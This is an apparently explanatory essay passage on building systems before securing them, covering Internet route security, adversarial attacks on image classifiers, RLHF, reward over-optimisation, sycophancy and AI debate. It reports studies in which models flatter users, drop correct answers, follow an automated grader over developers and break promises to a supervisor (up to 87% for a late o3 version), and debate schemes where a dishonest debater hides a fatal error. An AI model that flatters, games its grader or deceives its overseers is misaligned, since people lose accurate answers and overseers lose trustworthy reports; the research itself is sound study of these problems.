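The designers of RPKI built it from existing security technology so that people could adopt it with familiar tools, but this also made it complicated. *Pruning the Tree* (2025) reports that more than half the time spent checking records goes on work that isn't essential. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) identifies vulnerabilities in both RPKI's specifications and its software, so the repair itself now needs hardening.

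Some late repairs were much easier than others. A website and a browser can encrypt their messages without changing the networks between them, so SSL spread while BGP remained unprotected. Programmers can likewise write new programs in Rust without rewriting the old ones. Route checking, by contrast, protects everyone only when thousands of separate companies do it, and each has to risk disrupting its own service.

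### Whether hardening could have come first

The case for building first is that a more secure Internet might never have been widely adopted. The designers wanted to connect existing networks and make joining easy. If every network had needed signed credentials, somebody would have had to issue them and persuade network operators to trust the issuer. A less secure rival could have spread faster. Nobody can test this, but Clark's point about the order of the goals makes it plausible.

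The original Internet was also, according to McCurley, a research environment where little more than people's reputations was at stake. At that stage it arguably fell under the exception that Yudkowsky's Coral makes for harmless products, but it kept the same basic design after banks and shops began using it.

The danger could probably have been foreseen. In 1972 Anderson warned that computers on a network accepted each other's messages as valid without good reason, so a malicious user who controlled one might compromise them all. This fairly describes BGP, which was created 17 years later. But Anderson's panel had no solution ready and recommended more research. Multics was designed with security as a main goal and still found customers, although it never spread as widely as the systems that followed it.

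The Arbital respondent's plan depends on a field shifting towards security in time. Operating system experts were ready to make that shift by 1972, but the companies selling the products had little reason to follow them. Christiano later feared that AI companies would have little reason to do so either. Those companies have already built products by training language models on human feedback.

Much of the delay in protecting routes also had little to do with technical difficulty. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that holders could have published records with minimal effort for nearly half the IPv4 address blocks that still lacked them. In China, only 4% of routes had records in April 2026. The national registry then began publishing them for the country's big Internet providers, and by July 81% of routes had them.

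## Image classifiers and a decade of broken defences

Researchers have written thousands of papers about protecting image classifiers, which is a small, exactly stated problem, but nobody has solved it. Unlike securing Internet routes, this work doesn't require thousands of companies to cooperate.

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. At the end of 2013, the paper *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* reported that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier choose the wrong label. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed alignment researchers an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A network correctly labelled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, it labelled the photograph as guacamole with 99%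 confidence. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

### The attack as a calculation

Developers train a classifier by calculating a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusting the network to reduce it. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that

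maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

- x is the picture, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and y is its correct label.
- f is the network and L is the loss.
- δᵢ is the change to the i-th colour value.

Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all.

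The attacker finds δ in small steps. A calculation called the gradient shows, for every colour value at once, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves each value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats.

A toy example shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker can lower the total by 0.96 by moving every value 8/255 in whichever direction reduces it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02. If a cat photograph has a total of 0.5, an attacker can therefore change the classifier's answer, but random noise of this size will not.

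The same calculation should make a defence easy to test. In Carlini's words, "if you can train your model, you can attack your model". He contrasted this with ordinary software, where people have to hunt for bugs one at a time. The tester attacks every picture in a test set and reports the robust accuracy, the share the network still labels correctly. But that figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the network more often.

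### Two reviews of published defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year, and defeated seven. The title refers to defences that make the gradient useless without removing the errors. For example, a defence might round off the colour values before the network receives them. A very small change usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack fails, although the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding step only when calculating the gradient.

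Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none had designed an attack against their own defence in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. That year Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. It took two months, according to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*

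One of the thirteen defences deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its designers tested it with an attack that calculated each step from a single random deletion, although the next deletion would be different. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, the attack became much stronger. Another defence trains a separate detector for each class to check the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected the defence to hold. But the designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, when it only needed to fool the detector for the class the classifier had chosen.

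| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the reviewers' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion and reconstruction | 35% | 15% |
| The same, also trained on attacked pictures | 50% | 32% |
| A detector for each class, checking a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| A detector for each class, with no separate classifier | 55% | 37% |

The second row is especially bad for the defence, because a similar network trained on attacked pictures, but without the deletions, keeps an accuracy of more than 40%.

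Tramèr and colleagues attacked the thirteen defences using only well-known tools, whereas Shamir had needed new mathematics to break the knapsack cipher. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical". They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. They also said that some of the techniques might still be useful. But the designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team never replied.

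The mistakes later became more basic. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) discusses a defence from one of the top computer security conferences. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who can change every pixel by half the range from black to white. That attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy across the ten digits. The designers also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%).

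The cause was a bug in the designers' test. Carlini changed one line of their code, and the defence's accuracy fell to zero. The designers added a new component and later made a longer set of changes, but he broke each version by changing one more line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) identifies the defence as Sabre.

In the talk to alignment researchers, Carlini demonstrated how to break a defence that he didn't name, though the details fit Sabre. The network labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy on a sample rose to 100% under the designers' own attack, which suggested that the attack was changing the pictures in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

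### What survived

The most successful defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training procedure. Developers look for the network settings θ that

minimise the average over training pictures of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

For each batch of pictures, the program first alters the pictures to fool the current network, then adjusts the network to classify the altered pictures more accurately. With the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

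They trained a network on 300 million artificial images and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%. The best figure is now 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 98 defended networks from the field's main leaderboard in July 2026. The network with that score also dates from 2024. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that can be added to an adversarially trained network to suppress small deviations of its internal values from their averages.

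In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had sometimes changed a picture so much that its old label no longer fitted. Perfect accuracy therefore isn't a sensible target under these rules, but the gap between 75% and 90% is still large, and more computing power is unlikely to close it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

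Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. The leading defended network labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended one. Bunzel found that defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones of the same or a similar design. He suggests that a company might accept a loss of two points for protection against attacks, but that a loss of ten could make the network unusable.

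The other surviving method, randomised smoothing, provides a guarantee instead of a test score. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and chooses the label that the network gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that label on a noisy copy and p_B the probability of the runner-up. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

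R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to a number of standard deviations. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the rest "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. The formula works because moving the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. At worst, the share of copies labelled "cat" falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches 1.28σ, or 0.32. Differential privacy uses noise in much the same way to limit the effect of a small change.

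The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented. But the distance is short: at 0.32, an attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values equally can move each by only about 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the usual limit. More noise increases σ but also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. The program can only estimate p_A by running the network on many noisy copies, so the guarantee takes a lot of computing and has a small chance of being wrong. Still, in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini named guarantees for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, as the result that had surprised him most.

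### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

In a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini presented this history as a warning. By his count, people had written almost 10,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. In 2020 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising steadily. At that rate it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but progress had nearly stopped.

He saw the same problem in language models. It is easy to make them behave well in ordinary use but hard in the worst case. He argued that attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case even when users aren't malicious, because if a determined attacker can't make a model deceive someone, the model is very unlikely to do it by accident.

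Carlini advised the audience to choose a problem that doesn't require solving adversarial examples, because otherwise "you're going to lose". He conceded that his own field might have chosen too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the network and can alter any pixel.

This is advice about choosing problems, and someone on either side of the Arbital dispute could accept it. But alignment researchers may not be able to follow it, because Yudkowsky's worry about systems that search hard for a high score applies here too. If a neural network does the scoring, as when developers train language models on human feedback, the search may find that network's errors even though nobody is attacking it.

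### Why language models are harder to test

An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than pictures. Carlini thought it might, because there are far fewer ways to vary a short text than a picture. But he said he could find out in two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

He and three colleagues developed this point in Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argued that the problems had become harder in three ways:

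- **Defining them.** An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed too much. Nobody has a formula for "harmful" text, and there is no natural limit on what a user may type.
- **Solving them.** Text comes in separate pieces, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually as one can a colour value. When the paper appeared, people were still better than automated searches at finding the worst cases, so designers had no strong automatic attack to train against.
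- **Evaluating them.** Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence uses the same judge to block answers, it gets a perfect score whether or not it works. Companies also change their models without saying so, which makes it hard for anyone to repeat a test.

Defences of language models have often failed, and their designers' own tests have sometimes made them look stronger than they were. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recommend studying smaller problems with clear answers to avoid repeating the history of image classifiers. For example, researchers could test whether a model uses particular slurs, which is much easier to check than whether its answers are harmful. They could also train a model to reveal a secret only when it receives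 a certain phrase. They would then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one must be weak.

Both papers include objections. Small problems may leave out the failures that matter, as happened with image defences that held up within the pixel limit but failed on simple changes of colour. With language, designers can also use a second model to read the request and the answer and block either, which they couldn't do with pictures. The task may also be simpler in one respect, because some kinds of text should never appear, whereas an image classifier has to stop calling cats guacamole while still recognising guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, so it is hard to define what should never appear and even harder to check for it.

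There are good reasons to simplify objectives, but the objective in image classification was already simple. The CIFAR-10 dataset is small and public, the limit on the attacker is exact, and anyone can check a label. This simplicity let outsiders expose bad defences within days or weeks, but it didn't lead designers to a defence that worked.

### Weak attacks or a missing idea

Schwinn and colleagues blame the lack of progress mostly on poor testing, with researchers trying to improve benchmark scores without checking carefully enough that the scores meant anything. The 2020 review supports this, since the designers could have found most of the flaws with tools they already had. They also had little reason to look hard, because a researcher who breaks their own defence may have nothing left to publish. Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, guesses that people don't realise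 how difficult the problem is.

But weak testing doesn't explain why the best score on the leaderboard has risen by only about four percentage points since 2023. Researchers have had AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, since 2020, and the leaderboard uses it to score every network. If poor testing had been the main obstacle, a good public test should have led to much faster progress.

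The other explanation is that researchers have been hardening classifiers without understanding why the errors occur. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), researchers still don't agree on the cause more than twelve years after the discovery. An early theory was that networks behave too much like the toy classifier above, in which many tiny changes add up. But this doesn't easily explain why multi-step attacks work so much better than single-step ones. Another theory is that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. Some researchers blame a shortage of training data, and others think such errors are unavoidable when a picture consists of thousands of numbers.

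Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They measured how many independent directions a picture can vary in while a network stays confident that it shows, say, a cat. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had about 3,060 such directions out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. The region of pictures that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore fills so much of the space of possible pictures that almost any photograph of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, but even the most robust had about 250 directions. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that shrinking the regions directly would make a network robust.

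The field plateaued more because it lacked a workable idea than because its testing was weak, though weak testing better explains the papers whose defences were later broken. The two problems also made each other worse. When good and bad defences both score high accuracy, researchers can't tell which to develop further, and some of those thousands of papers built on defences that had never worked.

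Carlini compared this record with that of AES, which he called "basically perfect" after less than six years. Cryptographers had an advantage that he didn't mention on his slides. They can choose any function that scrambles the message well enough, as long as someone with the key can reverse it, whereas designers of classifiers need a function that matches people's judgments about which pictures show cats, and nobody can write that function down.

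This case partly supports both sides of the Arbital dispute. Yudkowsky's advice to presume that every idea is flawed would have spared the field many bad papers. Besides eliminating ideas, attacks became the main component of adversarial training. Researchers also had a precise definition of security almost from the start, unlike the inventors of public-key encryption. But years of attacks have not produced an agreed explanation of the errors or a defence that comes close to human performance, which supports the respondent's view that someone also has to look for approaches that could work at all.

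Companies adopted machine learning without waiting for reliable defences. When researchers discovered adversarial examples, the problem was mostly academic because hardly anyone used machine learning in practice. By 2024, Carlini wrote, machine learning models were driving a significant fraction of the largest companies. A company that doesn't expect to be attacked has a good reason to choose an undefended classifier, since it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures and costs less to train.

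## Training language models on human feedback

Alignment researchers had more success than the designers of defences for image classifiers. They developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to produce what people say they prefer. It worked well enough for companies to build products on it, and researchers measured most of its weaknesses afterwards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. This suits games that keep score, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF only requires people to recognise a good result when they see one:

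1. People compare two outputs and choose the better one.
2. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score.
3. The training procedure adjusts the main model to produce outputs that get high scores.

The reward model is there because the main model needs far more judgments than people have time to make.

### Backflips and video games

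Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose between them. The reward model learned to predict the choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the total reward the model gives a clip. If clip A gets 2 and clip B gets 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings.

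On eight robotics tasks, a program trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that received the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a lot in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of human labour and about $25 of computing.

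The paper also reports that when people compared clips only from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same volley going indefinitely. Continuing to collect comparisons as the program's behaviour changed fixed the problem. Like the inventors of RSA, Christiano and colleagues looked for faults in their own idea before they published it.

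### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, a language model that often ignored instructions because it had only learned to predict text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the main model to increase

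r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model that had only imitated examples.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term penalises answers that the imitating model would rarely have given. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation, which happens when a model finds answers that score well without being good.

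The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 also received a few examples of what to do. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Smaller models cost less to run, whereas the respondent on Arbital had worried about safety methods that make AI 100 times as expensive to run.

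RLHF was therefore workable, but Ouyang and colleagues reported that it still had faults. InstructGPT still made up facts and accepted false premises, and it reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. During training they put helpfulness first even when a request might be harmful, because the alternative required difficult decisions that the researchers left for later.

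### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and possibly to be unworkable, because people can't always judge consequences and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to took little interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical anyway.

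Christiano therefore wanted to remove the mundane obstacle first. He argued that researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about it, and that few people will care about a speculative flaw in something nobody has built. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, also need most of the same components. This is close to the plan in the Arbital comment, but now there was evidence that the first step had worked.

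The main objection is that RLHF made models more useful, and so sped up their development and sale, without solving the harder problem. A commenter under the post credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. An estimated 100 million people used ChatGPT that January. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. The commenter then pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had apparently launched without RLHF and behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Others blamed poor training data for Bing's behavior.

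By the end, Christiano and the commenter were fairly close. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen. Neither had data to settle the question. Christiano's reply also weakens his own case, because if companies would have adopted the method anyway, the benefit of developing it early was mainly extra time to study its failures. He conceded that the most compelling argument against the work's importance was that researchers could have waited for someone else to do it.

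Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad, and some harmful behavior looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervision, and study those models.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

The endless Pong volley was a small example of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, then optimised a language model against one of them.

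In the simplest version, the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The gold score then changes by

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score rises by 1.25 when d reaches 2.5, then falls, and by d = 5 the whole gain has gone. The smaller model's score goes on rising, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

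Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty like InstructGPT's had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. The experiment leaves out the errors people make when judging answers, because the gold model was right by definition.

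Some newer methods train the main model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall with these methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as a limit on what such training can achieve.

Over-optimisation happens because a reward model, like an image classifier, makes errors that a search can find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that RLHF partly trains the main model to exploit the reward model. Training a model to imitate human examples carries less of this risk, because it only rewards matching the examples, but it also limits the model to roughly human performance.

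### Flattery

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2021 that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for one form of this, called sycophancy. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

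To see whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favoured true answers. The researchers then wrote the most convincing flattering replies they could to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored these replies above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time.

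This didn't prove that RLHF was the cause. Some kinds of flattery increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but flattery was already present when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of fairly small open models, saved at different stages of training, and found two habits with different origins. Every model that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models but appeared in every version with further training. Some of those versions had only been further trained to imitate example answers, so people's comparisons can't be the whole explanation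 for this habit either.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a public version of its model GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and it later added a training signal aimed at the problem, according to a source listed in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of flattery in 106 models.

### Whether a model follows its grader

Companies now also train models with automated graders, such as programs that check whether computer code works. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. When both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell by watching the model which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell.

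They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, because models often recognise a test when a request describes the grader's preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither style affects how the code runs. If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how much more the model follows the grader than the leadership.

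Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, whether the grader was compared with the leadership, users or an imaginary European law. The gaps between those three changed much less.

They then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

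| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. So such a model may do well on a developer's honesty test only because it has learned what the test rewards.

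The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The average gap was 86 points for a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. But the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports mixed evidence for an increase on two of the four main coding tests. OpenAI had not yet safety-trained any of these versions of o3, so the figures don't describe the product it released. The graders were also automated, so the study shows a danger of training against a score in general, and is weaker evidence about human raters.

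If the finding holds more widely, it partly supports the objection that RLHF hides problems. Punishing a model for breaking promises may only teach it that this grader penalizes broken promises. The finding also gives some support to Christiano's answer, since the researchers could study the problem in versions of o3 that had no safety training to conceal it.

### What deployment added

Critics had predicted the main failures. Hay had described an agent that seizes control of its reward, Cotra had warned about appealing but wrong answers, and Christiano himself expected people to misjudge consequences. But nobody could have worked out on paper that 700 comparisons would be enough to train a simulated robot, or how far a model could raise its score before its answers got worse. Gao and colleagues expected larger language models to over-optimise much faster, but found that the gold score peaked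 at almost the same distance for larger and smaller models.

Most of this evidence came from building systems rather than releasing them. The Pong program was an experiment, Gao and colleagues used no human judgments, and the versions of o3 came from inside OpenAI. Customers contributed some, because InstructGPT learned from requests they had sent to earlier models. More than half of these requests asked for writing or ideas, which the standard tests of the time hardly covered. The GPT-4o episode showed that a flattering model could pass a company's checks. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to build a basic method early, but a much weaker reason to sell it to 100 million people. He allowed that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a really destructive decision.

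Deployment hasn't made individual models hard to change. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update by itself, whereas repairing the Internet's routes takes thousands of companies. Training models to score well is harder to give up, because any replacement has to produce models that are about as useful. A company that removes flattery may lose some customers, since people sometimes prefer flattering answers. Højmark and colleagues expect models to follow their graders more as every leading company expands its reinforcement learning.

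Christiano always intended RLHF as a first step towards methods that could handle its deeper problems. He expected those methods to start working on fairly small language models, but later judged that his size estimate was off by a factor of about 100. As a result, companies were selling models trained with RLHF before those methods were ready.

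## AI safety through debate

Christiano hoped that RLHF would be followed by other methods, including debate between AI systems. Human feedback works only when people can recognise a good answer, and they may miss the faults in answers from a system that knows more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second, equally capable system look for those faults. Researchers have since attacked and revised the proposal several times, mostly before anyone had used it to train a highly capable model.

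### A judge who checks one step

In the 2018 version, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train both by having the system play against itself, as they do with programs for the board game Go. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

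Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of how many primes there are below 16. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says 7. The judge can add, but only has time to check whether a single number is prime.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 4 primes below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3.
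2. Alice divides the 3 into 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
3. Alice says that one of the 2 is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the second.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If Alice splits a false total, at least one part must be false, so Bob always has something to dispute. She can split a true total truthfully, which leaves Bob no winning reply. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes below a billion takes about 30 rounds.

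The general version of this argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. A judge alone can settle only questions that are quick to work out. With one AI system to supply evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as a sudoku. Each further round of objection and reply adds harder questions. Irving and colleagues showed that a long enough debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A novice who can't tell whether a champion's move is good can still count the score after two champions have played the game out.

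The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Bob has to know which half of Alice's total is false. This is easy below 16 but can be extremely hard in a large range.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. Two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. This was an easy test for honesty, because neither program could lie about a pixel. The paper also lists ten reasons to worry, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear and that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

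### A flaw that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano then tried the game with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions. The dishonest players found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a player could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, so the copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. Another rule made evasive players state explicit claims that an opponent could dispute one by one.

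In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick they could not stop, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the kind used in RSA encryption. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring RSA-2048. Dividing the range again doesn't help, so the dishonest debater isn't caught, even though the same procedure exposed Alice's lie about the primes below 16.

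The honest debater can reply that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge accepts this complaint, good arguments lose, and if the judge ignores it, bad ones win. Checking steps at random doesn't help either, because if one step in 10,000 is false, each check has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

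Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example itself to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To make one, a dishonest player picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the player's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The player argues that the claim is true and implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the player is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

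As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest player could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They had hoped that a debater's expertise would let it find the error. But experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. An argument that a layperson can follow may be structured quite differently, so knowing the answer may not help anyone find the false step.

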